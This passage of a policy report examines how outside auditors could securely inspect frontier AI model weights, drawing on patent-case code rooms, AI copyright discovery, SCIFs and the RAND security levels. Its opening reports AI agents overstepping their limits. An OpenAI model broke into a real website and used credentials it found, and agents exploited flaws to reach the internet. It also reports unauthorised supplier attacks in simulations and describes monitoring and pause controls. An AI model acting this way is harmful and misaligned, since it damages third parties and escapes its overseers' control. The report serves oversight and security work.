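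The other incident involved Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. Irregular told the models that its test environment had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) reports that the fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real website. An OpenAI model mistook the real site for part of the exercise, broke into it, then found and used login details for it. At the time of the report, Irregular had identified no effects beyond the site's own data but was still investigating.

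A machine with no physical route to the internet would have prevented this. A restricted connection gives less assurance. In OpenAI's internal tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in an internal software service that could reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of its approach to outside testing. The review was to cover:

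- how to identify high-risk evaluations and agree on their scope;
- when to allow internet access or weaker safeguards;
- what to expect from testers on isolation, login details and monitoring;
- when to stop a test, and how to report an incident.

This announcement set out an agenda for future requirements on testers. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described stricter controls for the company's own research and evaluation runs. Under these, a breach of one system should not by itself open a path to the internet. Automated monitors examine what agents do, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring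 adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. If OpenAI asked the same of outside testers, smaller organisations might struggle to pay for it.

AISI also now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and is introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions while a test runs. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Simulations therefore let evaluators study at least some of this behaviour without exposing real organisations to it, although they may miss routes that an agent would find on the open internet.

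The July incidents did not require auditors to handle weights, but a weight review could involve an even less restrained model if the auditors fine-tune it not to refuse. A supervisor watching the auditors may not notice what an agent is doing over a network, so supervision cannot replace isolation. Isolation can make hacking tests less realistic, but probes, gradient searches and checkpoint comparisons do not need the open internet, so auditors could run them on an air-gapped machine with little loss.

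## How source code is reviewed in patent litigation

For more than a decade, US courts have used supervised rooms and offline computers to protect the source code of commercial software. Source code is the text programmers write to tell a computer what to do. When a patent owner sues a company for using a patented method in its software, the best evidence is often in that code. The company usually has to let the other side, which may be a competitor, examine it.

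Courts control access to source code with a protective order, which sets who may see confidential evidence and under what conditions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California has a template for patent cases, the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*. The district includes San Francisco and Silicon Valley, home to many software companies and AI developers. The two sides in a case can adapt the template, including its optional rules on source code, and ask the judge to sign the result.

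WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, uses this template in a guide for judges to show how courts balance secrecy against the need for evidence. The template sets separate levels of protection for ordinary confidential material, material that only lawyers and approved experts may see, and source code.

### Who may see the code

The opposing company's engineers and managers may not see the code, and its in-house lawyers normally may not either. The company's outside lawyers, the experts they hire, the court, and support staff such as court reporters may see it. An expert must never have worked for either side or a competitor of either side and, when hired, must not expect to do so.

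Before an expert sees any code, the lawyers must send its owner the expert's name, CV and current employer. They must also list everyone who paid the expert for work in the field in the past five years, and every case in which the expert testified in that period. The owner has 14 days to object in writing, with detailed reasons, and the two sides have seven days from the objection to try to settle it. If they fail, the side that wants the expert can ask the judge for permission, and the owner must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need. The owner cannot veto an expert, but an objection can take up to three weeks to reach the judge, and the expert cannot see the code until the judge rules.

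Each expert signs a statement, under penalty of perjury, agreeing to obey the order. The expert also accepts that the court may punish a breach as contempt and can enforce the order even after the case ends.

### What happens in the room

The owner puts the code on a secured computer in a secured room, usually at its lawyers' office. The computer has no connection to the internet or to other computers. The code must be in a form that reviewers can reasonably read and search, but they may not copy any of it onto a device.

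The owner's staff may watch the reviewers, but only to make sure that nobody records, copies or transmits the code without permission. This limit protects the reviewers, because someone who watched their screens would learn which files they thought important, and therefore much of their argument.

Reviewers may ask for paper copies of limited portions of the code needed for court filings, expert reports, witness interviews or the trial. They may not use the printouts as a substitute for reading the code on the computer. The owner supplies the pages, each numbered and labeled confidential, and can object if the request is too large. The reviewers' side keeps the pages locked up and may not scan them. It must also record everyone who has inspected any of the code, on screen or on paper.

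### What reviewers may do afterwards

A reviewer who has studied a rival's source code cannot forget it, and could use that knowledge to help draft patent claims that cover the rival's product. Claims define what a patent covers, and the patent's owner can sometimes amend them or apply for related patents.

The template includes an optional prosecution bar ("prosecution" here means obtaining patents). It forbids anyone who has seen the code or other "attorneys' eyes only" material from helping to write or amend patent claims in the same field. The bar starts when the person first gets access and lasts until two years after the case ends. It doesn't stop a reviewer from later joining a competitor, though the duty of confidentiality continues.

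Within 60 days of the end of the case, each side must return or destroy the other's protected material and certify in writing that it has done so. Lawyers may keep an archive of court papers and expert work, even if these contain protected material. The confidentiality duty lasts until the owner releases the other side in writing or a court lifts it.

### How courts settle disputes over the rules

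In 2013, a patent owner called EPL Holdings asked for changes to the template in a case against Apple. According to *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*, a summary of the ruling by the law firm K&L Gates, the court refused to change the printing rules, under which reviewers must justify a request for paper copies if the code's owner challenges it. The court also refused to let EPL make electronic copies. The two sides would have to discuss any electronic submission of code to the court beforehand. They also disagreed about recording devices in the room, and Apple promised to provide a landline, presumably because reviewers would have to leave their mobile phones outside.

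The owner of the source code bears the burden of proof when it wants to keep an expert out, and reviewers must show why they need any page they want to take away. A review of model weights could divide the burden the same way, because a qualified person in a supervised room usually poses less risk than a copy outside it.

The two sides agree on many changes, so the court does not have to rule on a dispute. In a patent case against Nokia, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California replaced part of its standing rules at the parties' joint request, in its *Order Re Joint Motion for Entry of Supplemental Protective Order*. The new terms provided two computers that could not connect to any network, even a local one.

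Note-taking and review software are more open to negotiation, because the Northern District's template mentions neither. Lawyers usually negotiate these terms, and Software Litigation Consulting's *Source Code & Software Patents*, a guide for lawyers and experts, warns that they often accept restrictions without understanding how these will affect the examination. An expert who cannot install a suitable search tool, for example, may have to read by hand code that a program could have sorted in minutes. AI auditors could have the same problem if lawyers agree to the terms before anyone has planned the tests.

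### Training data in the copyright cases

Authors, newspapers and music companies have sued AI developers for training models on their work without permission. To prove this, they need to look for their work in the training data, which developers treat as a trade secret. *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (Rao and Crudo, 2025) explains that most of the rules for inspecting this data follow those for source code, with a stand-alone computer in a secure room, approved reviewers, and limits on notes and printouts.

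An early example is *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case brought by book authors. In autumn 2024, a judge adopted rules under which the plaintiffs would examine training data on an isolated computer, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). eMarketer's *OpenAI faces pivotal moment in AI copyright battle* reports that the inspection was to take place at OpenAI's San Francisco office and was the first time the company had opened its training data to outsiders.

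The amount of data soon made it hard to search. Rao and Crudo compare the 100 million lines of code in Meta's Facebook app with the 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, used to train Meta's Llama 3. In *Tremblay*, the authors who sued had to cancel a search for a single book in one dataset because it would have taken more than six hours.

In January 2025, the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over one dataset, English Colang. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI ordered to turn over “English Colang Dataset” to book authors* (2025) notes that the dataset was apparently hard to navigate under the agreed inspection rules. The court kept its security requirements, and Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up as AI Developer Ordered to Produce Training* (2025) reports that the judge told the parties to file, under seal, an updated plan for protecting the data from a cyber breach. Inspection conditions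 that make the work too slow can therefore weaken the case for keeping the material in the inspection room.

The size of the data can also help the developer limit an inspection. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the court limited the inspection to refined data, partly because the raw data was much larger. Rao and Crudo suggest that developers could provide an index or a list of hashes instead. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Identical files have identical hashes, so an author could check for an exact copy of a book without seeing any other work. But changing a single character normally changes the hash, so this method would miss edited copies.

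### The rules for inspecting Anthropic's data

The most detailed example comes from a copyright case against Anthropic. In February 2025, Bartz, Graeber, Johnson and Anthropic asked the judge to approve rules they had agreed on, set out in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection Protocol* (2025). The rules go well beyond the patent template.

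| | Template for patent cases | Rules proposed for Anthropic's data and code |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Office of the owner's lawyers, or another agreed place | Anthropic's San Francisco offices, or a secure place of its choice |
| Software | None specified | The programming language Python and four common packages; reviewers can request more |
| Notes | No rule | By hand, or on a computer that Anthropic supplies; no copying of data into notes |
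| Monitoring | Visual, only to prevent unauthorised recording, copying or transmission | The same, but from outside the room |
| Copies | Limited portions on paper | Reasonable portions as labelled electronic files |
| Record of visits | List of everyone who has inspected the code | Log that reviewers sign each day, with times of entry and exit |

To add a tool, reviewers must buy any licence it needs and give Anthropic the software at least five days before they want to use it. If Anthropic objects and the two sides try but fail to agree, the reviewers can go to the judge. To take material away, reviewers save it in a special folder and identify where it came from, for example by file and line number. Anthropic then has five business days to hand it over or object. If it objects, the two sides meet within another three business days.

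The rules for notes are less strict. At the end of each day, reviewers can copy their electronic notes onto a device and take them away. Anthropic supervises the copying, but its lawyers should not read the notes, because US law protects a lawyer's preparation for a case from the other side. The notes carry the highest secrecy label, and the court may punish anyone who misuses them.

Litigation puts the privacy of reviewers' notes first and relies on legal penalties to deter leaks. In a weight review, developers would probably want to check the auditor's notes, since notes can give away a training method, but reading them may also reveal the auditor's tests. An audit without legal penalties for leaks could have someone independent of the model's builders check the notes.

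### The erased searches of November 2024

The New York Times and other newspapers sued OpenAI in a separate set of cases in New York. In a letter to the court, they complained that OpenAI had answered their questions about its training data by offering to let them inspect it. They thought OpenAI should search the data for their articles itself. Offering access can shift work onto the reviewer, even when the developer could do it more easily.

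OpenAI let the newspapers search on two virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on larger ones. According to eDiscovery Today (2024), the newspapers' lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching in about three weeks from 1 November. At an assumed rate of $500 an hour, 150 hours would cost $75,000, not including reports or testimony. The patent template doesn't limit the length of a review or the experts' fees.

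On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the machines, according to a letter from the newspapers' lawyers quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. OpenAI denies destroying any data. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the company writes that the newspapers had asked for a change to the machine's setup, that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive they should not have used for storage, and that they only had to run their searches again. Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (2024) reports that both sides gave the judge their versions.

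Even if OpenAI's version is right, the reviewers' work was on a machine that the other side's engineers could change. Repeating a search also takes time, and an auditor may need the original results to show how they reached a conclusion. Auditors working on a developer's equipment therefore need storage that the developer's engineers cannot alter, or a protected backup that stays in the room.

### Later orders and the dispute over searching

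The New York court later required OpenAI to produce much more. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a judge upheld an order for 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had proposed to search them itself and hand over only a selection, but the court refused. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million records of ChatGPT's output. OpenAI says that it removes or masks personal details in the 20 million conversations, and that its controls are meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant ones.

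In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly misrepresenting its ability to search its training data. The New York Times (2026) reported the publishers' claim that a deposition, an interview under oath, showed OpenAI could have supplied the data they had long sought. The claim is an allegation, and The New York Times is one of the publishers making it. But it concerns a problem that any outside reviewer can face, because someone who does not know a developer's systems has to rely on its staff to explain what is possible.

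These orders cover training data, source code and records of conversations, but none provides for inspecting model weights, so they offer no direct precedent for a weight review. It is unclear whether weights would count as source code under the patent template, which defines source code as computer code, formulas and specifications that describe a program's algorithms or structure in detail. Weights are none of these in the ordinary sense, although they determine what the model does. The parties could avoid this dispute by giving weights a separate category, as the parties in the Anthropic case did for training data.

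### Reading code and running weights

An expert can read source code, follow its steps and explain them to a judge, partly because programmers name the parts of a program and often add comments. A file of weights contains only numbers, and almost none of them means anything by itself. To learn something from it, an auditor has to run the model or analyse the numbers with other software.

Code for a patent case can usually fit on an ordinary computer, but a frontier model needs many linked AI chips and the software to run it. The initial tools in the Anthropic rules included scikit-learn, a Python package that can train a simple probe, but nothing designed to run a large language model. Reviewers could ask for more software or raise concerns about the hardware, and could go to the judge if the two sides disagreed.

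An auditor may also need to do more than the reading and searching that the patent template provides for, such as fine-tuning a copy of the model or changing its activations.

The printing rules fit weights particularly badly because a page of weights would prove almost nothing, whereas a page of code can prove that a program contains a certain step. Auditors would want to take away test scores, charts and transcripts, which are new material. Whoever checks these results would need to judge what they reveal about the model, which takes more expertise than counting pages.

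Training data is a closer comparison to model weights than source code is, because nobody can read trillions of tokens. Reviewers in the OpenAI cases had problems with slow searches, awkward tools and lost results, and a weight review could have all of the same problems.

### Looking for something unknown

In a patent case, the expert knows from the patent what to look for. Suppose the patent claims a method with three steps: record a user's location, compare it with a stored list, and send an alert. To show infringement, the expert has to find code that performs each step. The copyright plaintiffs also knew what to look for, since they were searching for their own books and articles.

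A safety auditor often doesn't know at the start whether the model has a hidden ability, a secret trigger or no serious fault at all. In the UK sandbagging game, the blue team had the weights and still missed most of the answers, partly because it could not tell real signals from harmless oddities. Such an auditor needs to change methods as results come in. If each new tool took five days to approve, four tools requested one after another would add twenty days to the review.

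A model auditor also has more trouble knowing when to stop than a source code expert does. Once the expert has found all three steps of the patented method, the case has the evidence it needs. If a search of the whole program fails to turn up one of the steps, the expert can be fairly confident that it is missing, unless the code is very large or obscure. An auditor who finds no fault in a model can report only which tests found nothing.

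The difference is smaller for narrow audits. A developer might claim that a safety filter reads certain activations and blocks certain answers. An auditor could check that claim much as a patent expert checks for a patented step, and advance approval of tools would cause less trouble.

### Access without a judge

The rules for reviewing source code in litigation work partly because a judge can enforce them. If the owner rejects an expert, a tool or a request for copies, the reviewers can ask the court to decide. Courts have ordered OpenAI to hand over material it wanted to withhold, and lawyers can question a company's employees under oath. In a voluntary audit, the developer can refuse any of these requests or end the review, unless it has given up that right by contract.

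Even when a judge can order access, getting it can take years. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and in July 2026 they were still disputing whether OpenAI had been honest about its ability to search its data. A cooperative developer could give an auditor useful access much sooner.

Developers also lose some protection, because an auditor who breaks a contract mainly risks a lawsuit, not the contempt finding that can follow from breaking a protective order. Stealing trade secrets is still a crime in the United States even when no court order applies, as it was for the former Google employee who faced prosecution.

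Some litigation rules would also be hard to copy. A ban on anyone who has ever worked for a developer or one of its competitors would exclude many of the people best able to study a frontier model. The prosecution bar is easier to adapt because it restricts only one kind of later work. An audit contract could temporarily bar reviewers from designing competing training methods.

Punishment after a breach is also less useful for weights than for code. A court can order a competitor to stop using stolen code in a product, but weights posted anonymously can spread to people whom no court can identify. A weight review therefore has to depend more on preventing copies than a code review does, even if the auditors have signed the same promises.

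## How classified facilities and air-gapped computers are run

Governments have long let people work with secrets that must not leave the building. In the United States, certain intelligence is so sensitive that a top-secret clearance alone is not enough to see it. People may normally read or discuss it only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that the government has accredited for the purpose. Many SCIFs contain computers on classified networks, which are separate from the internet.

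### What makes a room a SCIF

Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), sets the same physical and technical requirements for these facilities (SCIFs) across all US intelligence agencies, partly so that agencies can use each other's. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the details. The outer walls must muffle speech enough that nobody outside can understand it, and some rooms need shielding to block the faint radio signals that computers give off.

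Guards must normally reach the room within 15 minutes of an alarm if staff lock the classified material in safes, and within about five if staff leave it out overnight. A room full of AI servers would resemble the second case, because staff can't lock a running cluster in a safe.

A company needs a government sponsor to set up a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), and an accrediting official must approve the plans before construction starts and inspect the finished room. Accreditation can lapse or end, and the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010) sets the criteria. Officials reinspect the room at least every five years, and the people who run it inspect it every year.

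Rooms simpler than a SCIF suffice for ordinary secret and top-secret material, according to the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024).

### Who and what may enter

A clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. Before seeing any of those secrets, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning their task requires the information. The person who holds the information decides whether a visitor needs it.

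Before a visit, the host confirms the visitor's clearance through official channels. Staff record who came, when and why. If someone without the right clearance, such as an electrician, has to enter, staff put sensitive material out of sight and warn their colleagues, sometimes with a flashing light. A cleared escort stays with the visitor throughout. The escort has to know the room's security rules in order to recognise and stop violations.

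Phones, smartwatches and personal laptops normally stay in lockers outside. The responsible agency can approve exceptions, for example for a hearing aid.

Private companies that hold classified information follow the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)*, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The manual's section *Safeguarding classified information* makes companies responsible for classified material in their custody. They must try to detect anyone who brings it in or takes it out without permission, which usually involves searching some people at the door.

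### How data moves on and off a classified computer

The government must authorise a computer system before a company processes classified information on it. The computer records who logs in and what they do, and security staff review the records. Companies must also run an insider threat programme to look for signs that a cleared employee may be misusing access.

A drive or other removable storage device that is plugged into a classified computer normally counts as classified at that computer's level from then on, even if it carried in only a harmless file. The main exception is a device that the computer cannot write to. Bringing data in is therefore much easier than taking it out. To remove an unclassified file, a trained staff member checks it for classified or hidden content, copies it to a fresh device and records the transfer.

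Some tasks also require two people, so that neither can act alone. Agencies have long used this rule for top-secret encryption keys, and some apply it to data transfers, but it is not required for every file.

These practices would suit a review of model weights. The drive that carries the weights to an isolated machine could stay in the room until staff destroy it, and a second person could watch each transfer of results.

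An air gap also fails if someone carries malicious software across it. In 2008, a flash drive infected a US military laptop in the Middle East, and the malware spread to both classified and unclassified networks. In 2010, William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, described the case as the most significant breach of US military computers up to that time. In an AI audit, test software that the auditors bring with them poses an equivalent risk, so someone has to inspect it before it reaches the machine that holds the weights.

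### Waiting times and costs

An agency, or an employer with classified work, has to sponsor anyone who applies for a clearance. Investigators then check the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, and interview people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out most of these investigations. By its figures for late 2024, the fastest 90 per cent of top-secret cases took about 250 days on average from start to finish.

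The investigations are fairly cheap. In the early 2020s, the agency listed a price of $5,000 to $6,000 for a standard top-secret investigation, so clearing four auditors would cost $20,000 to $24,000 at those prices. The eight-month delay would harm an audit more, because a developer may release several new models in that time.

The room is more expensive, though builders' estimates for SCIFs vary widely, from a few hundred dollars a square foot to more than a thousand. At $1,000 a square foot, a 500-square-foot room would cost $500,000, not including AI chips. Planning, building and accrediting one commonly takes a year or more. An organisation can avoid much of this expense and delay by sharing an accredited room, if the responsible agencies agree.

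### Leaks by cleared people

In 2022 and 2023, Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents on Discord, an online chat service. He had a top-secret clearance and maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit. At first he typed out what he had read, and later he took printed documents home and photographed them. In 2024, a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

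The Air Force Inspector General's report on the case (2023) found that colleagues and superiors knew of as many as four instances of questionable behaviour. They had seen him look at intelligence he did not need for his job and, once, write on a note while doing so. A few people knew most of the story but did not report it in full because they feared security officials would overreact. The Inspector General concluded that a full report could have ended the leaks months earlier.

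The unit had also weakened its own controls. It encouraged technical staff to attend intelligence briefings so they would understand the purpose of their work, which blurred the need-to-know rule. Nobody monitored printing, so a member of the night shift could print large numbers of documents.

Edward Snowden, who took documents from the National Security Agency (NSA) and gave many of them to journalists in 2013, had more technical power. He was a contractor who had worked as a system administrator. System administrators keep computers running and can often reach far more data than ordinary users. The House Intelligence Committee's review (2016) estimated that he removed about 1.5 million documents.

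After the leak, the NSA's director announced a two-person rule for system administrators. But in 2016, the Defense Department's Inspector General found that the agency had not fully carried out its reforms. For example, it did not consistently lock its server racks.

Both leaks involved failures to apply existing or promised rules, so they are weak evidence that the rules don't work. Stricter supervision would probably have caught Teixeira sooner, but no rule could have stopped him from remembering what he was allowed to read. Vetting and walls reduce the risk from an authorised person without removing it. A visiting auditor could remember a training method and write it down later, much as Teixeira first leaked intelligence. Snowden's case suggests watching server administrators at least as closely as visitors.

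### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report for the US research institute RAND, adapted this thinking to AI companies. It identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defined five security levels, each by the strongest attack that a system should probably be able to stop.

| Level | Kind of attack | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
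| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

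An auditor who steals for personal gain is a threat at the third level. An auditor recruited by a foreign intelligence service could be part of an attack at the fourth or fifth level, and the same locked room would give much less protection. The estimates also predate AI models that can find and exploit serious software flaws with little help, so a small team can now probably do more than its budget in the table suggests.

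In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought AI companies could not reach SL5, at least without help from government security agencies. The measures they proposed for it resemble the rules of a classified facility and include a completely isolated network for the weights, frequent device inspections, and hardware with most of its means of communication disabled.

The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists that works with AI companies and government, has since been writing more detailed requirements for the fifth level. It argues that developers have to prepare years ahead because they cannot quickly replace buildings and chips. Accrediting an auditor's room above SL3 does little to protect the weights if the developer's main cluster meets only SL3.

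### Frontier models on classified systems

Several frontier models already run in classified settings, mostly so that government staff can use them. The best-documented case is at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In January 2025, the laboratory agreed with OpenAI to install the company's reasoning models on Venado, one of its supercomputers. That August, the laboratory announced that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). This put a working copy of the weights on the laboratory's machine.

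Los Alamos runs Venado and shares it with researchers from the other two US nuclear weapons laboratories. OpenAI said some of its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety and suitable uses. The project gave scientists o3 to use in their research. It therefore shows that a developer will entrust weights to a government laboratory, but not that the developer would let outsiders examine or alter them.

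Placing weights in such a laboratory also puts two valuable targets in one place. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that hackers seeking commercial AI secrets could also pick up information related to nuclear work.

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, was closer to an audit. The agency began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its staff tried to get the model to give dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in a top-secret environment. NNSA had to run the tests itself because checking an answer about weapons design can require classified knowledge.

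After a year of tests, NNSA gave Anthropic warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic used them to help build a filter, which it reported was 96 per cent accurate in early tests. Government experts could therefore improve a commercial product without revealing the secrets behind their advice. The public accounts describe NNSA trying to provoke bad answers, which requires only black-box access, and give no sign that it examined the model's weights.

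Claude also became available for classified work through Palantir, which supplies software to the military. As at Los Alamos, the purpose was to use the model. Scientific American reports that in late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a Palantir platform approved for material up to the secret level.

The annual US defence law for fiscal year 2026 requires the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer to set testing standards for publicly available models in classified environments, according to ETO AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*.

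### Government tests before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supplied versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow tests in classified environments, and experts from other parts of government can take part.

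In June, President Trump gave the security agencies a larger role through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order provides for nondisclosure terms and protection against insiders, but it does not specify whether access means queries, activations or weights.

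The voluntary part begins only after a model has been labeled. Developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, and the government may choose not to tell them the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). In August, the NSA's deputy director wanted access to all models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The article, which relies on unnamed sources, adds that CAISI kept testing models internally. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the administration about the reported halt.

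The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems would become a more attractive target if they gathered sensitive details about many companies' models. Sending auditors to each developer's site would avoid this, but each site would then need good security.

### What civil audits could borrow

A civil audit that adopted the whole classified system would lose many of its best auditors. By official counts in the late 2010s, about four million people held US clearances or were eligible for them, but few of them can search a language model for a hidden objective. An independent evaluator without a government contract would also struggle to find a sponsor for new clearances.

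Foreign experts would face a higher barrier. US rules reserve clearances for citizens, though others can get limited access in rare cases. The eCFR's *Procedures* also requires a company's security officials to be US citizens in all but exceptional circumstances. An evaluator with foreign owners may have to change how it is run before it can hold classified material. These rules would affect organizations such as Apollo Research, which began in London, and many AI researchers who work in the United States.

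The exclusion has exceptions. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's specifications include a chapter on spaces in US SCIFs for staff from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which are close intelligence partners. Staff from the UK's AI Security Institute might gain entry this way, but a university researcher from France or India probably could not.

Secrecy also makes findings hard to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the June order the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* is more sympathetic, suggesting that the tests mainly give the government early knowledge of new hacking abilities, which it has reason to keep private. That is a fair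 reason to keep intelligence work secret, but it does not help the public learn whether a model is safe.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the test methods classified. Export controls have worked this way for decades, with public limits on the strength of encryption, for example. Companies would know when a review applied to them, but outsiders still could not check whether the test was sound.

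Most weight reviews need not be classified. The US government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a company's weights do not become classified just because they are valuable or dangerous. A developer can put lockers outside a room, keep a log, escort visitors and require two people for every transfer without requiring auditors to have clearances. It can also hire foreign experts and let them publish. However, without classification, the developer cannot rely on government background investigations or the criminal penalties for leaking classified information.

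Tests that depend on government secrets, such as nuclear weapons design, still need people with security clearances. For the classified hacking tests, the Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure rooms and technical staff. These centres do not depend on developers for money, so they could challenge a company's account of its model. They are less independent of the government, because the agencies whose judgments they would review also fund them.

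## How a weight review runs, from entry to exit

Having outside auditors review a closed frontier model's weights in a supervised room is still largely a proposal. Planners have to combine rules from patent cases, classified work and audits inside AI companies, where parts of the process are already established.

### The reading-room proposal

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish (2024), in *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, proposed that auditors study model weights in secure reading rooms modelled on SCIFs. Their opinion piece, published on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, was partly a response to the online leak in January 2024 of a 70-billion-parameter model from the French developer Mistral. Mistral had reportedly given the full model to a few other companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it. Those companies were building products, not auditing the model,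 but Volkov and colleagues treat both as cases of sharing weights.

Visitors to the proposed room hand in their phones and belongings. The walls block sound and radio signals, armed guards protect the room, and staff regularly search it for hidden devices. Inside, auditors can work as they wish, but they cannot carry paper or flash drives in or out.

The article also describes a milder measure, a locked-down laptop with no USB ports and no way to connect a printer or second screen. Its operating system does little more than check the user's identity and connect to the developer's research tools. Auditors can take in information only as fast as they can read it on the screen. The developer could also monitor the laptop for unusual activity and lock it remotely.

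Volkov and colleagues acknowledge two main drawbacks, upkeep and inconvenience. They do not know how much the room would slow auditors down, but mention possibilities from 20 per cent to a factor of ten, which would stretch a four-week review to most of a year. They still believe that rooms in universities and cities with many AI companies could easily be worthwhile, but leave the calculation to later work. A reviewer commenting on the copy they posted on the forum LessWrong adds, as anecdotal evidence, that US defence policy staff assume AI development will use SCIFs at some point.

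The strict ban on carrying paper out is a problem because auditors have to report what they found. A university room would also need either its own copy of the weights, which creates another target for thieves, or a connection to the developer's servers. A true SCIF needs a government sponsor, so most civil audits would have to use an ordinary room with similar rules. The idea of a guarded room is sound, but the proposal barely covers what happens before auditors enter or after they finish.

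### Agreeing the questions and tools

Before the visit, the two sides write down what the auditors want to find out and which operations they may perform. The agreement should specify, for example, that auditors may record activations from every layer of two named checkpoints and fine-tune a copy of one. It should also list the software, the computing time and the kinds of results that may leave the room.

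Hurel and colleagues recommend rules for unexpected discoveries, including one that requires auditors to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours if they find an ability that could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. Prompt reporting gives the developer time to act and spares auditors from deciding alone what to do with a dangerous result.

A written plan stops auditors from exploring material unrelated to their task and stops the developer from refusing a tool it has already accepted. But it can be too rigid for an open-ended search. For example, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in was originally planned for two days on the premises. The researchers then had questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and later needed a more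 complete set of transcripts. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

That worked because OpenAI cooperated. The plan for a weight review could include time for a second visit and a quick way to approve new tools. Auditors can also rehearse on an open model of similar design, so they don't spend the first day in the room fixing their own code.

### Vetting the auditors

The developer checks each auditor's identity, employment and conflicts of interest, and the auditors sign confidentiality terms. Hurel and colleagues recommend security screening for individuals and requiring a check of the evaluator's own security before access begins. The second check matters because auditors may store transcripts and draft reports at their own office, which the developer's guards don't protect.

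Auditors who pass these checks should not all get the same permissions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends need-to-know rules, time limits, and a dedicated team that monitors how each person uses their access, looking for anomalies and permissions it can withdraw. The advice concerns people who work on the developer's models, but it would suit visitors too. In a team of four, one person might be allowed to start fine-tuning runs while the other three only read the results.

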